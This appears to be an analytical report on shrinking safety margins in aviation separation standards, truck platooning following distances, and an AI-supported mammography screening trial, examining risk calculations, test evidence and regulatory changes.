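*European airspace safety rules 'flawed'* (*New Scientist*, 2003) reports an objection to the safety case for Europe written by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. The objection came from Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University. Collision-avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Ladkin argued that such a manoeuvre could bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one much sooner because flight levels were only 1,000 feet apart. He also thought that nobody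 understood well enough how pilots and controllers respond to these alarms.

Ladkin cited three events that the safety case had not dealt with: an Airbus A340 that climbed suddenly over the North Atlantic, a chain reaction of conflicts over Switzerland, and the collision near Lake Constance that killed 71 people in July 2002. Eurocontrol replied that collision-avoidance systems did not affect the safety of the new spacing. Joe Sultana, who ran its programme, said modern aircraft held their height precisely enough and that the alarms had caused no significant difficulties.

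Ladkin also met Sultana and two colleagues for about three hours in Brussels. As Ladkin, in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, recounts, he had asked for a calculation that sorts traffic situations into types and adds up their risks:

total risk = sum of (risk in each type of situation × how often it occurs)

The Eurocontrol managers told Ladkin that a project on collision avoidance had already done this. He read the project's reports and found that the researchers had taken radar data from a couple of days, simulated the same traffic at the new flight levels, and seen no events that worried them. He found no calculation that added up the risk from each type of situation. Eurocontrol's separate list of hazards covered only pairs of aircraft, so it left out the chain reactions he was concerned about.

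European controllers handled about 8 million flights a year, soon to be 10 million. At two hours per flight, he estimated, it would take 10 to 20 years to accumulate the 200 to 400 million flight hours in which the safety case predicted one collision. Eurocontrol would need even longer to verify the predicted rate. By the 3/p rule for testing, 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 2.5 per billion hours requires 1.2 billion hours without an accident, or 60 years at 20 million hours a year.

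Ladkin showed that the evidence did not support a number as precise as Eurocontrol's. His examples are weaker evidence that 1,000 feet is too little separation. The two aircraft near Lake Constance were at the same level before they began to descend, so a 2,000-foot rule would not have separated them.

The broader concern about human error proved justified, though. *Operational Error in European RVSM Airspace*, a later safety alert, warned pilots and controllers that the estimated collision risk had increased because operational errors had continued to rise. RVSM (reduced vertical separation minimum) is the industry's name for the 1,000-foot rule. The altimeter calculation does not include these operational errors.

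### The navigation paradox

The 550 metres of sideways error in Reich's model reduce the risk of a vertical collision. If an aircraft is at the wrong height, it will usually pass to the left or right of the one it meets. More precise navigation removes this protection, an effect known as the navigation paradox. ICAO states that a loss of vertical separation becomes more likely to end in a collision as sideways navigation improves.

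The table shows how quickly the protection disappears. It assumes the same double exponential errors and aircraft 45 metres wide. (The short formula above is accurate only when the errors are much larger than the aircraft, so the lower rows use the full curve.)

| Standard deviation of sideways error | Chance that the aircraft overlap sideways |
|---|---|
| 550 metres | 6% |
| 275 metres | 11% |
| 100 metres | 30% |
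| 50 metres | 54% |

With errors of 50 metres and ICAO's other figures unchanged, the risk would be about 23 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, nine times the target for height-keeping. To meet the target again, aircraft would have to pass each other far less often or keep their height far more reliably. In the European traffic that ICAO's panel studied, passings were less than a quarter as frequent as the calculation allowed, which left some margin.

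Under ICAO's rules, an airspace therefore passes the navigation check if its aircraft have a typical sideways error *greater* than 550 metres. If they navigate more accurately, planners must show that another factor compensates. Monitoring agencies must also watch for improvements in navigation equipment.

A collision over Brazil on 29 September 2006 illustrates the paradox. A Boeing 737 of the airline Gol and an Embraer Legacy business jet were flying towards each other on the same airway over the Amazon, both at 37,000 feet. The Legacy's flight plan called for a different height on that stretch, but the controllers had not told the crew to change level. The Legacy's transponder had stopped transmitting, so the controllers no longer received its height and neither aircraft's collision-avoidance system raised an alarm. The two aircraft's left wings collided. All 154 people on the 737 died,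 while the Legacy landed safely with seven on board.

For their wings to touch, the two fuselages must have been within about 30 metres of each other sideways. With the sideways navigation errors assumed in ICAO's calculation, two aircraft in this situation would miss each other about 94% of the time. Precise navigation made the mistakes about height much more likely to be fatal, though it did not cause them. A study of sideways errors alone would have rated both flights as excellent.

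Precise navigation keeps aircraft apart on parallel routes and away from mountains, so the better remedy is to restore the scatter deliberately. Over the North Atlantic, pilots do this by flying on the centreline of their route or one or two nautical miles to the right of it. Ideally, a third of flights would choose each option at random. If either aircraft over Brazil had been a mile to the right, they would have passed about a mile apart.

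ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) shows how airlines use these offsets over the North Atlantic (NAT). The last two columns below, calculated from its figures, give the chance that two of an airline's aircraft, one above the other on the same route, have chosen the same line.

| Airline | Centreline | 1 mile right | 2 miles right | Same line, opposite directions | Same line, same direction |
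|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| Average of the best four | 36% | 31% | 27% | 13% | 30% |
| Operator Y | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Operator Z | 70% | 13% | 11% | 49% | 52% |

When aircraft offset to the right, two flying in opposite directions share a line only if both stay on the centreline, because each one's right is the other's left. Operator Y's habit of flying one mile to the right therefore keeps its own oncoming aircraft on separate lines. But its aircraft flying in the same direction still share a line, now a mile from the centreline. A flight computer can easily choose an offset, but the choice has to differ between aircraft, or the errors that offsets were meant to make harmless become dangerous again.

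### A proposal for 500 feet

European researchers have studied whether to halve the vertical separation again. They would measure height by satellite navigation, which does not lose accuracy at high altitude as pressure altimeters do. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the project aims to add capacity so that fewer aircraft have to take detours or fly at inefficient heights.

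*Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, found that 500-foot spacing could in theory meet the target level of safety by a small margin. The calculation covers only technical errors in height, and the study lists problems that would need solutions first: collision-avoidance systems, jamming and faking of satellite signals, and legal liability when the signals are wrong.

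Any one of the technical problems could easily use up a small margin. Existing collision-avoidance systems work in airspace with 1,000 feet between levels, and they may classify an aircraft passing 500 feet away as a threat. The alarm could send a correctly flown aircraft towards the next level, also only 500 feet away.

Satellite altimetry would also change how errors combine. A faulty pressure altimeter usually affects one aircraft, whereas a jammer can affect the height measurement of every aircraft within its range. If only some receivers are affected, or if they fail in different ways, the errors do not cancel between aircraft as those caused by changes in the weather do. Calculations based on the accuracy of working receivers are of little use in assessing this case.

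Another part of the same project found a danger unrelated to measuring height, which is the swirling air an aircraft leaves behind it. This air sinks and can roll another aircraft that flies into it. Bauer and Koloschin (2025), in *Analysis of the wake vortex encounter risk under reduced vertical separation*, simulated two full days of European traffic, each with more than 20,000 flights. They chose one day with weak winds and one with strong winds, and simulated each with the current vertical spacing and with a spacing of 500 feet.

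Potentially hazardous encounters became three to four times as frequent on both days. Most happened 500 feet below the aircraft that produced the wake and 5 to 20 nautical miles behind it. Almost all of these were additional encounters, because wakes usually sink less than 1,000 feet and so do not reach the next level today. The average strength of the wakes encountered hardly changed.

The simulation used traffic from 2014 and simplified its flow, so the relative increase is more reliable than the absolute number of encounters. Bauer and Koloschin note that wakes have no official target level of safety, so nobody can formally call the result unsafe, but they think the spacing would probably be unacceptable without further measures, such as allowing it only in certain conditions or warning crews of wakes ahead.

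Flight Safety Digest's *Global Implementation of RVSM Nears Completion* (2004) reported that wakes had not been a significant problem with 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Reducing the separation from 2,000 feet to 1,000 still left the next level beyond the reach of most wakes, but halving it again to 500 feet would bring that level within their reach. Experience with the previous reduction would therefore not have predicted the wake problem at 500 feet.

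### Closer spacing over the North Atlantic

Over the North Atlantic, regulators have also reduced the distance between aircraft that follow each other at the same level. Radar does not reach most of the ocean, so controllers used to rely on occasional position reports. Since March 2019, satellites have picked up the position that each aircraft broadcasts, which lets controllers follow the traffic in real time. In *New separation standard permanently adopted over the North Atlantic*, NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, describes how it and its Canadian and Portuguese counterparts cut the spacing from 40 nautical miles to 14 and made the change permanent after a 19-month trial.

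Better surveillance helps. An aircraft flying 20 knots faster than the one ahead takes two hours to close a gap of 40 miles and 42 minutes to close one of 14 miles. Forty-two minutes is plenty of time for a controller who sees the aircraft continuously and can reach its crew. NATS also reports that controllers can now intervene much sooner when an aircraft leaves its assigned path.

The trial itself could not confirm that the target was met. Even at 2025 traffic levels, 19 months would yield about 3.8 million flight hours, while a risk of 5 per billion means one fatal accident in 200 million flight hours. The trial also continued into 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced air traffic. It was useful because controllers could observe deviations and because it showed that the procedures worked.

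ICAO estimates the region's collision risk each year from reported deviations and traffic data. It expresses the risk in fatal accidents per billion flight hours, and the target is 5 for each direction.

| Year | Sideways risk | Vertical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| 2023 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 33.1 |
| 2025 | 4.9 | 22.0 |

The sideways risk met the target in 2025 for the first time since 2021. The vertical risk, about one fatal accident every 19 years at current traffic, was more than four times the target. The annual estimates do not include the lengthwise risk, so they cannot show whether the reduction to 14 miles met its target.

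No accident happened in 2025, but this is weak evidence of whether risk met the target. With 2.39 million flight hours, the chance of a year without an accident is about 99% if risk is at the target and about 95% if it is at the estimated vertical risk.

Errors by air traffic control units and crews contribute more to the high vertical figure than altimeters do. The most common cause of risky events was missed, late or incomplete coordination between control units, for example when one unit did not tell the next about a change of level. Crews also failed to act on route changes sent by text message, or carried out the procedure for avoiding bad weather incorrectly. The estimates do not compare the same errors at 2,000-foot spacing, so they do not establish that the smaller vertical spacing made such errors more dangerous.

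Controllers prevented 90% of the deviations in the largest group of reported events, in which the flight plan differed from the clearance. The aircraft spent less time at unprotected heights than in 2024, partly because of satellite surveillance.

Two long events account for 44% of the vertical estimate. Without them the figure would be 12.4, still more than double the target. ICAO plans to use an updated model from 2026 that takes better account of surveillance and gives less weight to unusually long events. The first change seems justified, since a controller who can see an aircraft at the wrong level can correct it. The second will improve the estimate only if the old model exaggerated the danger of long events. Because the model is changing, a lower figure for 2026 will not by itself mean that flying has become safer.

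### When satellite navigation fails

The 14-mile spacing depends on satellite navigation in several ways. The aircraft uses it to follow its route and to determine the position it broadcasts. Its automatic position reports and its text link with controllers also need accurate time from the satellites. These systems therefore all depend on the same satellites, even though they are nominally separate and able to back one another up.

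Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones that lead a receiver to compute the wrong position or time. ICAO's *NAT GNSS Interference Procedures* (2025) reports that both have increased since February 2022. (GNSS means satellite navigation systems such as GPS.) Most of the interference occurs outside the North Atlantic, but some aircraft cannot restore their systems in flight and arrive over the ocean with navigation, position reports and text link all degraded. This common-cause failure affects the equipment that justified the smaller margin.

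Figures from Iceland show how often the failures coincide. *NAT actions on GNSS RFI*, a presentation by Patrick, a manager of oceanic air traffic services, lists 1,497 flights with signs of possible interference in Icelandic-controlled airspace in the first half of 2025. Of these, 780 had problems with the position broadcast, 1,043 had problems with the automatic reports to controllers, and 523 had both. If the two problems were independent and 20,000 flights had crossed the area, about 40 would have had both. With more flights, the expected number would be smaller.

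Affected flights also tend to come from the same places. In the ocean area controlled from New York, about 68% of them were flying west, and nearly half had departed from Istanbul, Doha, Abu Dhabi or Dubai. The numbers are still modest. Canadian controllers found signs of interference on about four flights a day (0.4% of traffic), 34% fewer than in the previous half-year. According to Patrick, 10 to 50 flights a day are affected before they enter the airspace off Ireland and Britain. These counts use different measures, so they can't be added to get a total for the ocean.

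### Whether there is room to go back

The reversion procedure begins with the crew, who must tell the first oceanic control unit which systems have failed. Controllers then update the flight's record and agree on a route and height with neighbouring units. What happens next depends on the remaining equipment:

- An aircraft that can no longer meet the stricter navigation standard but still meets the basic one stays at normal cruising heights, away from the most closely spaced tracks.
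- An aircraft that has lost its text link, automatic reports or position broadcast gets the most suitable route that other traffic allows.
- An aircraft that no longer meets even the basic standard must generally fly below 29,000 feet or above 41,000 feet. Parts of the Icelandic and Portuguese areas are exempt because controllers there have radar or similar ground-based surveillance and direct voice contact.

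ICAO says that early notice may allow a flight to continue with little or no change. If controllers find out only as the aircraft reaches the ocean, they may have to make large changes to its route or height, and sometimes to those of other aircraft. The procedure depends on crews' reports, but Patrick warns that crews have become reluctant to report interference because they may lose a good route.

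ICAO's procedure does not limit how many aircraft can revert at the same time, but each one needs extra space. Suppose aircraft are following one another at a single level, 14 miles apart, and one of them has to return to 40-mile spacing. The aircraft ahead of it and behind it are 28 miles apart and need to be 80 miles apart. The extra 52 miles could have held nearly four more aircraft at 14-mile spacing. If the affected aircraft has also lost its text link, it may need even more room.

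If every aircraft has to revert to the wider spacing, a stretch of 560 miles that held 40 aircraft can hold only 14. The other 26 must go to different levels or tracks, which may be just as full. Real traffic has gaps, and controllers can use several levels, so they can accommodate isolated cases. Fifty affected aircraft would be much harder to place if they arrived within an hour or two, after flying through the same interference, than if they were spread evenly over a day, at about two an hour. Sending them below 29,000 feet creates room but burns more fuel, which matters on an ocean crossing.

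Reversion also gives controllers more coordination work, since every change of route or height may require agreement between control units. Missed coordination was the leading cause of risky events in 2025. ICAO names satellite interference among the underlying causes of some events in which controllers did not correctly carry out the extra coordination needed. A return to the larger lengthwise margin can therefore increase the vertical risk.

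An aircraft that loses satellite signals can still estimate its position with its inertial system, which tracks every acceleration and turn. According to Patrick's figures, such estimates may be accurate to within 8 miles on a short flight without updates, but only to within 30 miles on a long one. A controller cannot rely on a 14-mile gap between two aircraft if either may be 30 miles from its reported position. The danger develops slowly when both fly at similar speeds, so controllers are likely to run out of room to separate aircraft before they run out of time to act.

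Today, when interference disrupts satellite navigation, controllers can still separate aircraft by height, because pressure altimeters work without satellites. An aircraft that has lost its exact position can remain 1,000 feet above or below its neighbours. If regulators adopted 500-foot spacing based on satellite altimetry, the same interference could also degrade vertical separation when controllers needed it to replace lengthwise separation. Keeping pressure altimeters as a backup would help only if enough flight levels were free to return to 1,000-foot spacing.

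## Road and track tests of shorter following distances

On the road, a simple formula shows roughly how much of the safety margin is there for the driver. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at the same speed, v, and the one in front brakes to a stop. To stop without hitting it, the follower needs a gap of

gap = v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2a)

where t is the delay before the follower starts to brake, b is the follower's deceleration and a is the leader's. The first term is the distance the follower covers during the delay, and the rest is the difference between the two braking distances. (If the follower has the stronger brakes, the formula can give too small a gap, because the vehicles may touch while both are still moving.)

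At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 45 metres before braking. A radio link that reports the leader's braking within 0.1 seconds cuts this to 3 metres. But if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at only 5, the leader stops in 75 metres and the follower in 90, so the follower needs another 15 metres however fast the electronics are.

| What triggers the braking | Delay | Distance covered during the delay | Gap needed, with 15 m for weaker brakes |
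|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1.5 s | 45 m | 60 m (2.0 s) |
| Radar | 0.5 s | 15 m | 30 m (1.0 s) |
| Radio link | 0.1 s | 3 m | 18 m (0.6 s) |

The link reacts fifteen times as fast as the driver, but the gap shrinks only to 30% of its former size because the distance allowed for weaker brakes stays the same. That distance makes up a quarter of the gap with a driver and five-sixths of the gap with the link. If the link fails and the vehicle has to rely on radar, it needs a gap 12 metres longer than the one it has.

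Goodall (2020), in *Bounds on Permissible Automated Vehicle Behavior on Virginia Freeways*, reports similar calculations for automated cars with a delay of 0.4 seconds. At 65 mph, a car that can brake as hard as the one in front needs a gap of only 0.4 seconds. A car that brakes at 5 m/s², the most that standards for adaptive cruise control allow, needs 1.6 seconds if the car in front brakes at 8.6 m/s². Even with no delay, it would need 1.2 seconds.

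### Platooning tests

Truck platooning means driving two or more trucks close together, which saves fuel because the trucks behind meet less air resistance. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts speed to keep a chosen gap. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link, so a truck can start braking when the leader does, before radar shows the gap closing. In the systems that the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) funded, a driver in each truck still steered and watched the road.

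*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) For Partially Automated Truck Platooning* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for three Volvo trucks that offered gaps from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. The researchers tested it on California freeways and a track in Quebec. The table combines track results from *Truck CACC Implementation, Field Test and Data Analysis Results* (Lu, 2018) with braking tests on a former NASA airfield from *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment* (Lu, Shladover and colleagues, 2022).

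| Test | Chosen gap | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady driving at 65 mph | 18 m (0.6 s) | 1.2 m |
| Steady driving at 65 mph | 6 m (0.2 s) | 0.6 m |
| Steady driving at 65 mph | 4 m (0.14 s) | 1.4 m |
| About 30 cut-ins by a car | 35 m (1.2 s) | 2.5 m from the planned distance |
| Speeding up and slowing down between 55 and 65 mph | 35 m (1.2 s) | 2.5 m |
| Leader braking at 1.0 to 3.5 m/s² | Not stated | 3 m, always wider |

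The trucks kept their distance well in steady driving. The largest error at a 4-metre gap was a third of that distance, apparently because the lead driver briefly switched off the automatic control by accident.

In the tests that involved changing speed, the trucks did so much more gently than they would in an emergency. Using the wheel brakes tended to switch off the automatic control, so the trucks slowed mainly with their engines, at no more than 0.3 m/s², a twentieth of the leader's braking in the example above. Even for such gentle manoeuvres, Lu advised against following closer than 10 metres.

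The airfield tests are the best evidence on braking. Each truck automatically braked at least slightly harder than the one in front, so the platoon spread out as it slowed. This works only while the trucks behind can brake harder than those ahead. A fully loaded truck can brake at up to about 5.9 m/s², so the followers can easily do this when the leader brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the leader brakes as hard as it can, a follower with worse brakes can't match it.

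Lu and colleagues planned to test how platoons perform in ordinary freight service, using four trucks on a 1,400-mile route between southern California and Fort Worth, Texas. *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023), published by Caltrans, California's transportation department, explains why FHWA stopped the project before they could do so. On the new trucks, any use of the wheel brakes disabled the automatic engine control until the driver turned it back on. The researchers and Volvo looked for a solution for a year but did not find one. They had not tested coordinated emergency braking on the track during this phase.

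### Crash risk below one second

Most of the evidence on crash risk at short gaps comes from simulations based on ordinary driving. For *Naturalistic Study of Truck Following Behavior*, Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings of professional truck drivers on US highways. The drivers stayed about two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, although the handbooks for their licences recommended five to seven. The researchers used the recorded speeds and braking to simulate the vehicle in front slowing down, with 10,000 runs for each combination of conditions. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash when a truck followed a car at 60 to 65 mph.

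| Headway | Driver reacting in 1.88 s | Driver reacting in 1.21 s | Automatic braking after 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 31.5% | 10.1% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 5.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 s | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 s | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% |

For human drivers, risk rises steeply at headways below one second. The near-zero figures for automatic braking are less informative than they look, because the simulated cars slowed by only about 1.2 m/s² on average and never by as much as 4. The automated truck braked at 4 to 6 m/s², so it almost always braked harder than they did. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at 5, as in the example, a truck following at 65 mph with a 0.3-second delay needs a gap of about 23 metres, but a half-second headway gives it only 14.5.

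The simulation also assumed that the automated truck braked harder than the human drivers, at an average of 0.5 g compared with 0.4 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s²). Some of the truck's advantage therefore came from harder braking rather than faster reactions.

### How legislators changed the following rules

A 0.6-second gap is illegal wherever the law requires two seconds, so companies needed exemptions before they could use platoons commercially. In 2015 Utah allowed closer following only in approved tests outside urban areas, and its transportation department had to report the results to legislators. The Utah Legislature's *Vehicle Platooning Amendments* (2018) removed these conditions. In a connected platoon, the two-second rule now applies only to the lead vehicle, but drivers must still keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance.

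In 2017, Arkansas exempted platoons from its rule that trucks stay 200 feet behind other vehicles. A truck travelling at 65 mph covers 200 feet in 2.1 seconds, so the two states had similar margins, stated in different units. By July 2019, 20 US jurisdictions had passed exemptions, according to *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning* (Scribner, 2019), a guide for legislators from a free-market think tank.

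Scribner argues that closer spacing would save fuel and let existing roads carry more traffic without costly widening. On safety, Bevly, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Heavy Truck Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, point out that frontal collisions are the most common highway accident for heavy trucks, and that a platooning system can reduce them without depending on the driver's reaction time. But a truck with automatic braking would get much of that benefit at the old following distance too.

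Trucks save fuel by driving close together, but the savings do not depend much on the shortest gaps. Shladover and colleagues found that three trucks at 65 mph together used about 6% less fuel at a gap of 0.6 seconds than when driven separately, and about 5% less at 1.5 seconds. In the example at 30 metres per second, a 1.5-second gap is 45 metres, which is 15 metres more than needed to allow for weaker brakes and a failed radio link. Shortening the gap to 0.6 seconds saves about one more percentage point of fuel and removes all of that protection. Volvo and FedEx used a 1.5-second gap when they demonstrated a three-truck platoon on a public highway in North Carolina, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

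Exemptions can also leave out the conditions that make a short gap safe. Utah's law requires electronic coordination of speed and braking, but it doesn't set a new minimum distance or require the trucks to have similar brakes. The broader of Scribner's two model amendments requires only automatic coordination of speed and is meant to prevent agencies from adding restrictions. When Utah dropped the reporting requirement, it gave up a source of evidence on whether its exemption was safe.

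Some following-distance rules exist mainly for other road users. Several states require trucks to leave enough space for another vehicle to enter safely. That space matters to drivers joining a highway or overtaking, however quickly the trucks can brake. Song, Freyre and Soe (2026), in *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning with Existing Infrastructure*, found that long platoons can operate safely on multilane highways but need strict limits on two-lane roads, where drivers overtake in the oncoming lane. They propose limiting the number of trucks in a platoon based on the road and oncoming traffic, and having platoons open a gap for an overtaking car.

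It is also unclear how often cars will cut into a short gap. Nodine and colleagues observed no cut-ins between trucks less than 30 metres apart and suggest that close following would nearly eliminate them. But the trucks in their recordings seldom drove that close, so cars had few chances to cut in. Lu and colleagues report many aggressive cut-ins at short distances during their tests. Several years later, FHWA was still studying how car drivers behave around platoons. Its *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024) used surveys and driving simulators.

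### Opening the gap again

A platoon returns to a larger following distance by slowing the trucks behind. In a 2017 demonstration on Interstate 66 in Virginia, a member of the test team drove a car between the second and third trucks at 55 mph. The distance in front of the third truck fell from about 35 metres to 15. The truck slowed by about 3 mph to open the gap, then sped up after the car left, taking about 30 seconds to return to its normal position.

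Lockridge (2019), in *Peloton's 9 Safety Principles for Truck Platooning*, describes the rules of a commercial two-truck system. Its maker, Peloton, programmed it to open the gap when:

- a car cuts in between the trucks, or too close in front of the leader
- someone jams the radio link
- the wipers or stability control indicate bad weather
- either driver asks for it

The gap widens until the driver behind can safely take over. Peloton also trained drivers to request more space when they expected a car to cut in, because they would usually see it coming before the system detected it. Radar can be slow to detect a close cut-in because it has a narrow field of view, so Lu and colleagues added a laser sensor that covers 180 degrees.

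Returning gradually to the longer gap is adequate if nothing else goes wrong for a few seconds. If the radio link fails at an 18-metre gap, slowing by 3 mph, as the truck in Virginia did, would add the missing 12 metres in about nine seconds. But if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² at the moment the link fails, the follower hits it about four seconds later, at a relative speed of 15 mph. The two events should rarely coincide if they are independent, but a collision that damages the leader's antenna could cause both.

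Unequal brakes are harder to deal with because the problem may not show until someone brakes hard. If overheated brakes slow the follower at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs a gap of about 40 metres even with a perfect link. With a gap of 18 metres, it hits the leader at a relative speed of about 19 mph. Peloton required modern disc brakes and compared the trucks' estimated stopping distances before letting them platoon. Putting the truck with the weaker brakes in front also helps, as long as the estimates are still right after a long descent.

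One advantage of very short gaps is that the trucks have little time to develop a difference in speed before they collide. If the front truck brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear truck at 5 m/s², two trucks 3 metres apart would collide at a relative speed of about 6 mph. At 10 metres, the shortest distance Lu considered safe, the relative speed would be about 10 mph. Both impacts would be much milder than most highway collisions, but even a light impact could make a heavy truck hard to steer.

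A leader that hits a solid obstacle may stop almost at once, without the long braking distance that the formula subtracts. The follower then needs 93 metres to stop, even with the radio link. From 18 metres away, it would hit the leader at about 61 mph. A human driver following at two seconds would hit it at the same speed, because the driver covers 45 of the 60 metres while reacting. But an automated truck that kept the old 60-metre gap would slow to about 41 mph before impact. Shrinking the gap therefore gives up a safety improvement that automation would have brought.

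The driver can do little if the software fails to brake. With an 18-metre gap and the lead truck braking at 6 m/s², the trucks collide in about 2.4 seconds. People in the virtual-reality study needed slightly longer than that on average just to take control of an automated car. An alert driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds still hits the lead truck at a relative speed of about 23 mph. Peloton showed the rear driver video of the road ahead of the lead truck, which may provide an earlier warning.

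A faulty software update could affect platoons on many highways at once, much as one cause stopped many robotaxis in San Francisco. Widening the gaps between vehicles would be a sensible response if the operator discovered the fault in time and the fault didn't also affect the software that widens them.

The tests were far too short to show how often these failures would happen. Josh Switkes, Peloton's chief executive, acknowledged that trucks had not driven enough miles in platoons to prove a safety benefit on the road. If ordinary trucks had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, then under the 3/p rule platoons would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher.

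### Platoons and driverless trucks in 2025 and 2026

Platooning has not become a common way to move freight in the United States. FHWA's 2021 evaluation, *Truck Platooning*, described the effect of the agency's projects on commercial development as "mixed or limited", and truck manufacturers doubted that the technology would be profitable. In July 2026, Song and colleagues were still using simulations to propose rules for platoons. The state exemptions have therefore produced little evidence about gaps below one second in regular operation.

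Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, but a truck travelling alone has no radio link to the vehicle in front, so it has to detect braking with its own sensors. There is also no way to ensure that the vehicle ahead has suitable brakes. The case for a 0.6-second gap therefore doesn't apply to a lone truck. Utah's exemption doesn't apply either, because it covers only vehicles that coordinate their speed and braking electronically.

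In other states the law may be less clear. Goodall cites a legal review which found that many following-distance rules apply to the "driver" of a vehicle. If a court decided that a driverless truck has no driver, these rules might not require it to keep any distance.

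## Controlled trials that removed a second person

Fatal truck crashes are too rare to count in a test, but breast screening misses cancers often enough for researchers to measure the rate. A randomised trial in Sweden used AI to take over part of a second radiologist's work. European researchers studied whether automation could replace an airliner's second pilot during cruise, but they had to rely on scenarios and a few simulator sessions.

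### One reader or two

In standard breast screening, two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), a practice called double reading. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, but that several countries struggle to maintain it because they lack experienced breast radiologists.

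*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which compared AI-supported screening with double reading without AI at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. After they excluded 19, the AI group had 53,043 women and the other had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

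In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists still read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists find cancers.

This reduced the reading work by 44.2%. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per woman, the AI group averaged about 1.12 readings, so roughly one woman in nine still had two readers.

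The trial's main aim was to measure how many cancers the screening missed. It did this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening follows. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the results in January 2026. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, taken from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

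| Outcome | With AI, one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

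The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. Statisticians call this tolerance a non-inferiority margin, which is different from the safety margins discussed elsewhere in this report. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

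ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That is too strong. The two groups had about 82 and 93 interval cancers, and chance alone would often produce such a difference. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48), but these numbers are small too.

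The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 per 1,000 in the other group. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra cancers would have surfaced later or never caused trouble. Finding them raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers hardly changes. Early detection may still help many of these women, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

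MASAI also made two changes at once, removing the second reader for most women and giving the remaining reader AI support. No group had two readers and AI support for every woman. Such a group might have found even more cancers, which would mean that removing the second reader lost some of the benefit of adding AI. The trial therefore supports the arrangement as a whole, including two readers for women with the highest scores, but doesn't show that a second reader adds nothing for the other women.

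Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to directly replacing a radiologist with AI. It compared several ways of reading the same women's images. According to the review, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The review advises against pooling these results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions.

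### Faults that a trial can miss

A randomised trial measures average performance well. It exposes both groups to ordinary errors, including ones nobody has thought of, and counts their effect on patients. But a rare failure can affect the result only if it happens during the trial, and even then it may barely change the average.

The 53,043 women in the AI group provide many observations of ordinary reading errors but very few of faults in the software they shared. For a fault that affects every clinic at once, the trial is a single test lasting 604 days. If no such fault occurred in that time, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence only that such faults happen less than about 1.8 times a year.

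If a faulty update had given every woman a low score for two weeks, it would have affected about 1,200 women, about ten of them with cancer. If the lone readers had missed three more of these cancers than usual, the number of interval cancers would have risen from about 82 to 85. Two groups with identical screening would typically differ by about 13 by chance, so nobody would have seen the fault in the trial's results.

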